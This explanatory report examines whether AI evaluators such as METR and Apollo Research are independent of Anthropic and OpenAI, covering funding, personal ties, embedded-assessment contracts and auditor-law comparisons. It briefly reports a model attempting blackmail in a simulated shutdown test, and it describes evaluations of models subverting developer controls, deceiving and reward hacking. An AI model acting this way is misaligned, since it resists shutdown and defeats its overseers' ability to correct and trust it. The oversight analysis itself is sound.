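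On Monday 14 September the Substack author Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), announced that he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. He wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off", and that METR was part of it. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post had drawn nearly five million views, and said it had not checked whether Bass was right.

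Conservative media then turned to METR's people. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), published on 16 September, repeated three findings from the New York Post:

- Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI.
- METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism at university.
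- METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford, which the Post linked to the movement.

The Blaze concluded that these ties created opportunities for "evaluation bias, moral dilemmas, fraud, and corruption", but gave no example of any. The phrases "globalist cronies" and "cultish movement" are simply abuse. Christiano's friendship with Amodei is a fair reason to ask about METR's independence, but a degree from Oxford is not, since most people who study there have nothing to do with effective altruism.

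The next day the Washington Examiner widened the story in Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), compared AI safety specialists to the "censorship industry", its name for the researchers and officials who had worked against online disinformation. It objected that Barnes had advocated open borders and that METR collaborated with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Barnes's opinions on immigration have no evident bearing on how METR tests a model. The foundation meant the comparison with disinformation research as a warning that people who present themselves as neutral experts on safety may end up with power over what others can publish or build.

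El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, which covered the dispute more calmly than most, reports that Sacks also publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR refuses money from AI companies, and its conflict-of-interest policy states that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but Bass's main charge was about METR's donors and what they own.

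Anthropic went ahead despite the campaign. On 15 October the company said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks and incidents, though it may require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. In November Amodei proposed that federal law should provide for embedded evaluators, which made it more important who chooses and pays them than it had been under a voluntary scheme.

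### Bass's argument

Bass mixed facts that anyone can document with inferences and insults. His argument has six premises.

1. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, owns Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, which make up most of its portfolio. The shareholding is a fact, since Moskovitz has said that the couple's Anthropic shares are entirely in their foundation. The value is an estimate. Protos traced it to Forbes, which put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% of that is $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is the top of the range.

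2. Good Ventures provides most of the money for the organisations that fund METR, so METR depends on it. This is an inference. Bass's main post identifies no grant that leads from Good Ventures to METR, which also has donors outside effective altruism, among them Schmidt Sciences.

3. METR cannot afford to harm Anthropic, because many of its funders would collapse if Anthropic failed and will have more to give if it prospers. This is an inference about motive, and it needs the first two premises.

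4. The same donors pay organisations that spread alarm about AI, notably the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover the subject. The payments are a fact. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's present name, lists $3.7 million in two awards to Tarbell, and Tarbell acknowledges that most of its funding as of 2025 came from there. It also says that donors do not control its reporting. Bass's description of the resulting articles as "AI Doom" is his opinion of them.

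5. Alarm makes Anthropic's models seem powerful and creates demand for rules that favour the company. The richer Anthropic becomes, the more alarm its backers can buy, whatever the real danger. This too is an inference.

6. The staff of these organisations belong to one community and move between them, which produces an "ideological monoculture". The movement of staff is a fact in METR's case, since it employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The claim that they all think alike is an inference.

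Bass concluded that neither METR nor the other groups could assess Anthropic independently and that Congress should investigate. He relied heavily on phrases that went beyond these premises. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", although by his own account the money came from a shareholder's foundation. He also compared Anthropic to a virus whose ideology "infects humans, not computers". Protos reported that other people were comparing Amodei's circle with that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in fraud, but noted that nobody was accusing Amodei of stealing customers' money.

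Two replies from the funders were true but did not refute Bass's argument. Moskovitz said that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, but Bass had complained that the foundation's grantees benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, pointed out that the shares had not gone to his organisation. But Good Ventures is its founding partner, so a more valuable stake could still mean more money for the causes they share.

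The claim that many of METR's funders would collapse without Anthropic is doubtful. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and as late as November 2025 Forbes valued the Anthropic stake at only $500 million. If Anthropic failed, his foundation would have less to give, but it was a large funder of AI safety before the stake was worth billions. Bass's third premise therefore supports only an ordinary conflict of interest, in which the donors would prefer Anthropic to succeed and METR's staff may know it.

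Bass also expected two opposite biases from METR. It would make Claude look safer than it is to protect Anthropic's share price, and more dangerous than it is to frighten the public into buying Claude and regulating its rivals. Bass could count a reassuring report as protection and an alarming one as propaganda, so no single finding could prove him wrong. Comparing METR's treatment of different companies would be a better test. If METR judged Anthropic more gently than OpenAI on similar evidence, that would support his theory, and if it was equally severe with both, that would count against it.

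Some organisations in the supposed network have behaved in ways that Bass's theory does not predict. In November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, which had been an Open Philanthropy grantee, signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build the technology it warned about. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is hard to reconcile with the theory that the network cannot let Anthropic fail. Bass might reply that even this criticism advertises how powerful Anthropic's models are, but calling a company reckless days before its share sale seems unlikely to raise the price. None of this settles whether METR is independent, because METR, unlike the Center for AI Safety, works inside Anthropic.

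One can doubt METR's independence without accepting Bass's theory about money or assuming that anyone is corrupt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised METR's candour but concluded that it was not, because METR has too few staff, they have friends at the AI companies, and they can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

### The old critics and the new

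The critics of 2026 repeated many of the arguments made in 2023. Both groups objected to Moskovitz's money, to the personal ties between donors and AI companies, and to the influence of unelected people. Both also believed that safety rules would protect the leading companies, and Bass added the claim that the donors held shares in one of them.

Politico's sources thought that fear of catastrophe distracted Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies, while Sacks thought it was producing such rules. Each had some evidence, since Congress passed no major AI law in 2023 or 2024 and California later passed SB 53. The earlier critics also wanted government to act against biased algorithms, whereas Sacks disparaged regulation he opposed as "Woke AI". Foundation for Freedom Online went further and treated AI safety as a continuation of the work on disinformation, although in 2023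 people worried about present social harms had been among the AI safety movement's sharpest opponents.

They also objected to different parts of RAND's funding. Politico and Cruz had objected to its private money from Open Philanthropy, whereas Foundation for Freedom Online objected to its public money.

The older theory, that a slowdown would help all the leading companies against newcomers, explains the reaction to Amodei's proposal better than the newer one, that it would benefit only Anthropic. Altman and Musk supported the proposal, which they had little reason to do if only Anthropic stood to gain. Three days after Bass's thread, Karpf (2026) took up the older theory in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should be policing itself. Karpf thought regulation could change the incentives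 that drive the race, so he and Sacks distrusted Amodei for opposite reasons.

The new critics contradicted both one another and earlier critics on China. In 2024, Jacobin had accused effective altruists of promoting an arms race with Beijing. Bass warned that Anthropic's alarmism would slow American AI until China won. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column written for The Blaze after the share sale, complained that Amodei had lobbied to limit sales of advanced American chips to China, a policy meant to keep China behind. Wilcox dismissed Amodei's warnings as science fiction but also criticized Anthropic because its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of a simulated shutdown test, the kind of safety test that evaluators do.

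## The case for evaluators paid by philanthropy, and its critics on independence

Supporters of METR and Apollo Research can accept that donors have opinions and still argue that donors should pay for the work. They can say that somebody outside the companies has to test the models, that company money would create a worse conflict of interest, and that governments were not ready to do the testing when it began. Gyges and several academics doubt the evaluators' independence for reasons that have little to do with effective altruism. They worry that a small evaluator has little power over a company that controls its access, whoever pays the evaluator's staff.

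### Why donors pay

An AI company's staff know its models best, but they work for the business that wants to sell those models. Outsiders bring other specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, and US federal law does not require it. Evaluators therefore have no guaranteed customers and depend on money from the companies, a government or donors.

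An evaluator that depends on fees from a few AI companies has a reason to please them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight such groups might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. In the best-known example of this problem, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts.

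In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it was paying for an evaluation of itself. Staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company with access like an employee's, testing its safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press release. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

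Government money would avoid this conflict, but neither Britain nor the United States had a body to do the testing when that work began. ARC Evals, now METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, months before either government announced its AI safety institute. Many of the people ready to do the work had come to it through effective altruism or the rationalist community, which had worried about the risks of AI for years. Critics can fairly infer that some evaluators share the movement's outlook, but the overlap can be explained without a plan, since few other people were preparing for the job.

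METR gave its own reasons in an appeal for donations. It reviews AI companies' arguments that their models are safe, which increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and what protections it added. To understand these arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies, and the companies' "skyrocketing" pay makes that hard. Donations pay the salaries that keep such people outside the industry. METR said it had never accepted payment from a leading AI company for running an evaluation, but admitted it was not immune from "conflicting incentives". At the time it was open to donations from those companies' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding. It has since stopped accepting them.

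Donors can also pay for work that no single company would order. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were launching a product. An evaluator that sold its services launch by launch would have little reason to do this. The companies still decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

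METR also described its role modestly after the 2023 tests. It said that its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation, that it did not need to be an auditor to do this, and that a government, another outside group or a company's own staff could use its methods. That is a good answer to critics who blame METR for not policing the industry in those years, but it became weaker in September 2026, when Amodei named METR as the kind of inspector he wanted inside AI companies and METR then sent staff into Anthropic. Other researchers can check a published method, but the public has to trust an inspector who has seen confidential evidence.

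### What donations cannot buy

Evaluators funded by donors still depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four and reduced the scope of its tests to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

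Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money still have an incentive to stay on good terms with them, because a company that dislikes a report can quietly offer fewer days of testing or a narrower question next time. METR disclosed in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist who mocked talk of AI takeovers in 2023, told CNBC that it is not enough for auditors to go unpaid. He said what matters is whether an auditor will suffer consequences for publishing an unfavourable report. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known people warning of AI takeovers, and Amuse on X placed his organisation in Anthropic's network. The two men disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both think the evaluators are too weak.

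METR's relations with Anthropic are some evidence against the worry about independence. METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim about automated research, yet later that year Anthropic brought in METR to investigate its models' hacking incidents. But this is one case, and a company that has to explain an embarrassing accident may want a known critic to look into it. METR and Anthropic also agreed that the inquiry was planned to last only eight weeks.

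The evaluators are also short of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and placed six of them at Anthropic in October. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the effect of this shortage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, disclosed that they had worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, which gave the three of them at most 18 working days there. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed only two days and then invited them back twice. There was too much material for three people to read in that time, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis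 of other AI agents' behaviour. They described these agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's, and Greenblatt later wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators disclosed these limits and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to assess than funding figures. METR disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre it shares with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. An evaluator may hesitate to publish something that will damage a friend's career, though that friend may also tell the evaluator where to look for problems.

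Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government. He told NPR that an evaluator needs experts, and that their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Freedman counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR therefore weighs "required skills and potential bias" against each other. The shortage of staff makes assessors' friendships at the companies matter more, because METR could more easily replace an assessor who has such a friendship if the field were larger.

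### The OpenAI agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire show how many of these objections a contract can meet without a law behind it. The company had already said that it wanted assessors to concentrate on four areas and follow seven principles, one of which gave developers time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026).

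The four agreements differ a good deal in what they cover:

- METR can question versions of the model saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the run's training and monitoring records, looking for failures that the company's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.
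- Apollo will ask whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a trick instead of doing the task.
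- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. thezvi thought it looked like contract work and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

The agreements are strongest on financial independence, at least in Transluce's case. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which is providing computing power, equipment and desks. The agreements also allow more time. Apollo's team of six, working full time for four months, will put in roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigators.

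The redaction terms are mixed. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if this seriously affected its conclusions. Transluce must also leave out of the published version any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will see at least one of these. Apollo had argued that embedded evaluators are necessary partly because such models may pose some of the worst risks. The complete report, including those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over OpenAI and also hears disputes about access.

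Attestation is OpenAI's formal confirmation that something an employee told an assessor is true. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, and the records Apollo can see do not show this, OpenAI has to confirm it before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule stops Apollo from publishing unverified claims as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report.

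OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff, and may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security. It chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing".

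Even employees on the approved list may be too wary of talking to be much help to an assessor. Weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak.

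OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans to give Transluce about eight more weeks, with broader access, in early 2027. Transluce sees the pilot as a first step towards a more complete assessment. But the details are not final, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the second. Although the contract involves no fee, it creates the dependence that Gyges and Kokotajlo worry about.

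The evaluators' best protection is their right to describe their own restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called this right an essential part of the pilot, and Apollo soon used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo complained publicly while its staff were still working at OpenAI, which is evidence against the claim that evaluators dare not criticise their hosts. But it could not force OpenAI to widen the access.

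Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, concluded that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say on much of it and sets different terms for each assessor. The different terms also make the results hard to compare. METR and Apollo might reach different conclusions about OpenAI's models only because OpenAI showed them different things.

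### How the law protects financial auditors

Critics usually model an independent inspector on the financial auditor, and the White House accord also uses the word "auditor". American auditors of listed companies get much of their protection from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* uses some of the same ideas, including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the company sets those terms itself.

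| Issue | Auditor of a US listed company | AI evaluator in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and choice | The company pays, but a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor and sets the fee | Donors pay METR, and Anthropic pays Accenture; the AI company decides whom to admit |
| Shares in the client | The law bans them for the firm, the staff on the audit and their close families | Each evaluator writes its own policy |
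| Other business with the client | The law bans bookkeeping and many kinds of consulting | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools |
| Job moves | The firm must give up the audit if someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer within a year | OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods |
| Missing evidence | The auditor must withhold a clean opinion, and the regulator generally rejects accounts without one | The evaluator can publish a description of what it did not see |
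| Dismissal | The company must announce it within four business days and disclose recent disagreements | The company can decline to renew the arrangement |
| Supervision | A public board inspects audit firms | Evaluators can adopt AEF-1 if they wish |

METR's funding makes it more independent than an auditor, but nearly everything else about its position makes it less so. Although clients pay their auditors, an auditor can still be fairly independent because the client must have an audit, must explain itself if it dismisses the auditor, and suffers if the auditor withholds approval. An AI company can do without METR, and so few companies build the most advanced models that losing one would cut METR off from a large part of what it studies.

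The auditing rules also offer a rough way to judge Bass's complaint about Good Ventures, the foundation that owns Anthropic shares and supports some of the evaluators' donors. An auditor can lose its independence by borrowing from a large shareholder in its client. Until 2019 the threshold was 10% of the shares, and since then the test has been whether the lender has significant influence over the client. Good Ventures holds at most about 0.8% of Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, because a charity hoping for another grant may be more anxious to please than a firm repaying a loan. Even so, a stake this small would be unlikely to disqualify an auditor, whereas Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools is much closer to the kind of side business that Congress restricted after Enron.

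Audit regulation also shows how pooled funding could work. The board that inspects audit firms gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which rises with their market value. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold the fee. A similar charge on AI companies would fund evaluators without letting any company choose its inspector, and evaluators would no longer rely on Moskovitz or any other donor. The charge would require a law, and the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

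### State laws on AI auditors

California has begun to write such rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, which devised the verification model, wants governments to license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps.

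A licence could change the balance of power that Kokotajlo described. The evaluator's authority would come from the state, which could withdraw it from an organisation that approved everything. But if companies still chose and paid their evaluators from among the licensed organisations, those evaluators would be in the same position as financial auditors, and their independence would depend on conflict-of-interest rules. A register does less, because on its own it is only a public list of auditors.

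The conflict-of-interest rules for such a system will have to settle the questions critics have raised about METR. They could disqualify people who used to work at an AI company, have close friends there, share an office building with the company's staff, or work for an employer that takes grants from a foundation owning the company's shares. If Bloomfield is right about how often experts' careers cross, banning all of these ties would exclude many qualified people. Banning only financial ties would be more likely to exclude Accenture than METR, and would not address the friendships that worried Gyges.

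Anthropic backed both Californian bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. This support may strengthen the suspicions of people who see regulatory capture, since the companies are helping to choose the system that will inspect them. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement. In July Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill, which Fathom helped to draft, relies on the same kind of verification organisations.

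## The money and personal ties behind METR and Apollo Research

Kevin Bass argued that METR depends on a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, but he identified no grant from the foundation to METR. Public records show that the foundation's money helped start Apollo Research and that METR has received money from an early Anthropic investor who was not part of Bass's argument. Most of the $71 million that METR raised in 2026 is not attributed to named donors.

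### METR's donors

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, to which Open Philanthropy gave $1,515,000 in 2022. METR says that the Center kept this money apart from the evaluations project, which outsiders cannot easily check. *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, a page on the donation site Every.org from METR's time inside the Center, said that gifts were expected to be spent on METR but warned that all gifts through the site were unrestricted. Donors of more than $10,000 could ask to attach a restriction, so the Center could separate large sums if a donor wanted it to. If METR's account is right, it gained from the 2022 grant only indirectly, because the grant left the Center with more of its other money to spend on evaluations.

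METR's first large gift came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a scheme housed at TED, the conference organisation, that brings donors together to fund ambitious projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the scheme raised about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, for Canary, a joint effort with RAND to build tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. The plan in The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) was that by 2027 any new AI system could go through rigorous safety tests before release. The page does not name the individual donors. RAND's *Canary* also credits the Audacious Project and says RAND supports related research from its own discretionary funds.

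The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for METR totals $752,000. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry, *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, lists $548,000 for the fund's 2025 round, including a $428,000 matching pledge, and names Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, so this is the best-documented gift to METR from an Anthropic investor. Even the fund's full $752,000 would equal only about 5.5% of the $13.6 million in contributions METR received in 2024.

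METR lists many other supporters on its website, but not how much they gave. One is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round as Tallinn and Moskovitz. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. Neither Schmidt nor Jane Street is usually counted as part of effective altruism, so critics who look only for effective altruists will miss some donors who could gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

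In August 2026 METR announced $71 million of new commitments, which Protos reported it had gathered over six months. That is more than five times its contributions for the whole of 2024, but commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years, whereas the 2024 figure covers one year. Protos made the increase look larger still by doubling the $71 million to an "annualized" $142 million, which assumes that METR would receive the same amount in new commitments every six months.

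Gyges wrote that METR's latest funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. This is the only part of the $71 million that anyone has publicly traced. He suspected that Coefficient Giving had paid RAND on the understanding that METR would get the money, but admitted that he could not prove it. RAND had an ordinary reason to support METR, since the two had worked together on Canary since 2024. If Gyges is right about the two grants, money from Moskovitz's philanthropy reached METR through one intermediary, whatever anyone intended.

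| Evaluator | Source | Year | Amount | Source's link to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Open Philanthropy, to the Alignment Research Center | 2022 | $1,515,000, which METR says the Center kept apart | Moskovitz, its main funder, had invested in Anthropic |
| METR | Audacious Project | 2024 | About $17 million | None known; individual donors not named |
| METR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | To 2025 | $752,000 | Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 investment round |
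| METR | RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded, according to Gyges | 2026 | $10 million | Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares |
| METR | Other new commitments | 2026 | About $61 million | Donors not known |
| METR | UK AISI | Not given | Not public | A government body that tests the companies' models |
| METR | Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds | Not given | Not public | Depends on the donors to each fund |
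| METR | Schmidt Sciences | Not given | Not public | Schmidt invested in Anthropic |
| METR | AI companies | Continuing | Free use of models, value not public | Direct |
| Apollo | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $1,535,480 | Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic |
| Apollo | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $2,178,700 | Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic |
| Apollo | Paying clients | 2025 onwards | Not public | Apollo asks the organisations it works for to pay |

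Free use of models is the only support METR gets directly from the companies it assesses. METR needs some of this access to run its tests, but it also uses the models for its own research and engineering. Gyges called this payment in kind and put its value at many millions of dollars, though he showed no calculation. He has a point that METR is not fully independent if it refuses the companies' cash but accepts their main product. However, the free access lends little support to Bass's theory, because several competing companies provide models and METR would have no special reason to protect Anthropic.

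### The Anthropic shares

Bass's figure of $7.7 billion assumes that the foundation still owns 0.8% of Anthropic, which was Forbes's upper limit. When a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller fraction unless they buy more. If new investors had taken a tenth of the company since Forbes's calculation, for example, 0.8% would have become 0.72%, and the stake would be worth about $6.9 billion.

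Protos dated the older estimate of $500 million to November 2025, when Forbes published it, while Bass (2026) dated it to early 2025, when Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved the shares to their foundation. Bass's date fits better, because investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and 0.8% of that is $492 million. Anthropic's rising valuation therefore increased the stake about fifteenfold in roughly fourteen months, which is the growth Bass had in mind.

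Bass also claimed that the Anthropic shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He may be right, but the foundation's latest available tax filing does not prove it. Protos found that the filing showed $10.1 billion in assets, with hundreds of public stocks listed by name and private investments in general categories. Anthropic is not named. If the $10.1 billion excluded the shares and nothing else has changed, adding their $7.7 billion value gives a portfolio of $17.8 billion, of which the shares are about 43%. They would exceed half only if the filing had already counted them at more than $2.4 billion.

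A stake of 43% would still matter a lot to the organisations that Good Ventures supports. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, and 5% of $7.7 billion is $385 million, more than five times METR's new commitments. The foundation could sell other assets to meet this requirement, so a rise in Anthropic's value can increase its giving even if it keeps all its Anthropic shares. This is the best support for Bass's claim that a richer Anthropic means a richer network of safety groups. But the foundation does not have to spend more on AI evaluators, and could spend the money on its other causes, such as malaria and farm animals.

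Nobody has produced a record showing that proceeds from the Anthropic shares reached METR. The 2022 grant to the Alignment Research Center came before the couple gave the shares away. The $10 million through RAND is the most likely to have included such proceeds, but Good Ventures held billions of dollars in public stocks, which are much easier to sell than shares in a private company. METR has, however, probably received money from a foundation whose wealth rises with Anthropic's.

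### Gifts from AI company staff

When METR appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, it was willing to accept up to nearly half of its funding from people at AI companies. Its rules are now much stricter. METR's *Why donate?*, updated after its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, says the group cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This also rules out gifts that an employee asks a charitable fund to make.

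Applied to the $13.6 million of 2024, the earlier limit would have let METR take nearly $6.8 million from employees of the companies it was assessing. There is no public figure for how much it took, if anything. METR could truthfully have claimed throughout that it had no funding from AI companies, because a gift from an Anthropic engineer is not a gift from Anthropic, but a reader who relied on that claim before the ban might have missed the difference.

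The present ban is still narrower than Bass's complaint because, as METR words it, it covers employees but not investors or former employees who have kept their shares. METR could accept a gift from a former Anthropic engineer with a large holding but would have to refuse one from a junior employee who joined last month, even though the engineer may have more to gain from the company's success. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has a similar gap. The company wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially, but this does not address evaluators whose donors hold the equity.

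### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

The New York Post's list of METR's personal ties omitted Holden Karnofsky, whose connection is the easiest to document. He once led Open Philanthropy, which funded METR's parent organisation, and was an unpaid adviser to METR. METR disclosed in *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on its website, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Dario Amodei's sister. While he advised METR, his household therefore stood to profit from the success of two companies that METR tested. Although METR did not pay him, he could still influence it as an adviser. METR now describes him as no longer affiliated, and Gyges wrote that he works at Anthropic.

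The other ties point in different directions:

- Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate, founded the organisation that METR left in 2023, so this tie says more about METR's origins than about its present management.
- Ajeya Cotra worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR's technical staff. Her tie is to a funder. She was also one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, which concerned OpenAI.
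- Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, worked at OpenAI before she set up the evaluations project. If former colleagues get gentler treatment, hers would favour Anthropic's main competitor.

These people cannot all be biasing METR's findings in Anthropic's favour. Their careers fit better with a small field in which nearly everyone has worked for, funded or lived with someone on the other side. That is less sinister than Bass's network but still a problem, because people in such a field may share assumptions that no outsider is there to question.

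Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced similar connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was its chief operating officer, and before that he was a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI has admitted both METR and Transluce as assessors, so a reader unaware of this connection might take agreement between them as two fully separate opinions. The head of Guidelight, another organisation in the survey, is a former OpenAI policy adviser who later ran the AI programme at Longview, one of METR's supporters.

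Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" as the funder, and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would trust the evaluators' word on pollution. The comparison is fair as a point about perception, which he considers part of independence, but it treats two kinds of funder as the same. A charity set up by an oil company would answer to the company, whereas Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation and holds at most about 0.8% of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that billionaires have given their shares to charity, and said his concern was the structure, not anyone's intentions. He disclosed that he had used AI extensively to draw his diagram of the connections and asked readers to report errors.

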